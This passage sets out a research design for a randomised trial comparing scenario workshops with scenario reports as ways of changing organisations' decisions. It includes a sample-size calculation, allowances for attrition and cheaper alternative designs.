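2. The decision owner writes down what the team currently plans to do, including the amount of money and the date, and gives a sealed copy to the researchers.
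3. The researchers pair teams that face similar decisions. In each pair, they choose one at random to get a scenario report and give the other a one-day workshop on the same scenarios.
4. A year later, assessors who don't know which route a team had compare its actual decision with the sealed plan, using contracts, budgets and other documents.

The researchers should define a "changed decision" before they start. They might count choosing a different option, moving at least 10% of the money or delaying the decision by at least six months. Under this definition, they would count a health department signing a two-year contract instead of the five-year one it had planned, but not team members saying that the workshop broadened their thinking.

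Suppose that 10% of teams change their decision after a report and 30% do after a workshop. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting that difference (the "power" of the test), with the usual 5% two-sided threshold for significance. The number of teams in each group is then:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8) + 0.84 × √(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7)]² ÷ (0.3 − 0.1)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold, the 0.84 comes from the power, and the 0.2 is the average of the two rates. The result is about 61.5, so the test needs 62 teams in each group, or 124 in total. Other assumptions would give quite different numbers.

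| Decisions changed after a report | Decisions changed after a workshop | Teams needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 32 |
| 10% | 30% | 62 |
| 20% | 40% | 82 |
| 50% | 70% | 93 |
| 10% | 20% | 199 |

The row that starts at 50% may well be realistic, because many plans change within a year for reasons unrelated to foresight, such as an election or a budget cut.

The researchers should also expect to lose some teams. In both the Brazilian and Canadian studies, about 19% of organisations gave no follow-up answers. At that rate, the test would have to start with 77 teams per group. Poor attendance would raise that number much further. If only 38% of the teams assigned to a workshop attended, as with the Brazilian mayors, a true effect of 20 points would show up as less than 8, and the test would need more than 300 teams per group. To reduce this risk, each team should commit to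 a date before the draw.

Running 77 workshops would be a lot of work, but RAND ran 52 of its AI games in about a year. Finding 154 teams willing to reveal their plans would probably be harder.

If the workshop changed more decisions than the report, the discussion might have mattered more than the scenarios, as with the American freight workshops. To find out, the researchers would need a third group that spends a day on its decision without scenarios.

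A changed decision isn't necessarily a better one, and a team that rightly kept a good plan would count as unchanged. Independent experts could therefore rate each sealed plan and each final decision without knowing which was which, including how well each would hold up in scenarios the team never saw. Johnston (2012), in *Developing the capacity to assess the impact of foresight*, also counts raising awareness and improving people's capacity to deal with uncertainty as forms of impact. A short questionnaire before and after could measure those, as long as the answers aren't reported as changed decisions.

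### Cheaper designs

Researchers would need fewer teams if each brought several pending decisions. If each team brought four, the organisers could pick two at random for the workshop and send a report on the other two, so 31 teams would supply 62 decisions for each route. However, people who learn to question their assumptions in the workshop might do the same with the other two decisions, which would make the workshop look less effective than it is.

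Another option is to give every team a workshop but draw lots for whether it comes before or after the decision. Teams are easier to persuade to take part because none of them misses out. This design would suit organisations that already run exercises and have more requests than they can meet at once. It compares a workshop with no workshop rather than with a report. It needs about as many teams as the full trial, but the organisers would be paying for most of the workshops anyway.

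The easiest design is to follow up on exercises that have already happened. DellaVigna and colleagues learned what had become of all 73 city experiments in about a year, after an average of four exchanges with each department. RAND and other organisers of AI exercises could similarly ask the officials who took part whether their agencies had acted on each recommendation, request the document showing the action, and ask whether the agency had planned it before the exercise. Without a comparison group, this can't show what the exercise caused, but it would give a first estimate of how often these exercises are followed by action, which anyone planning a larger trial would need to know.
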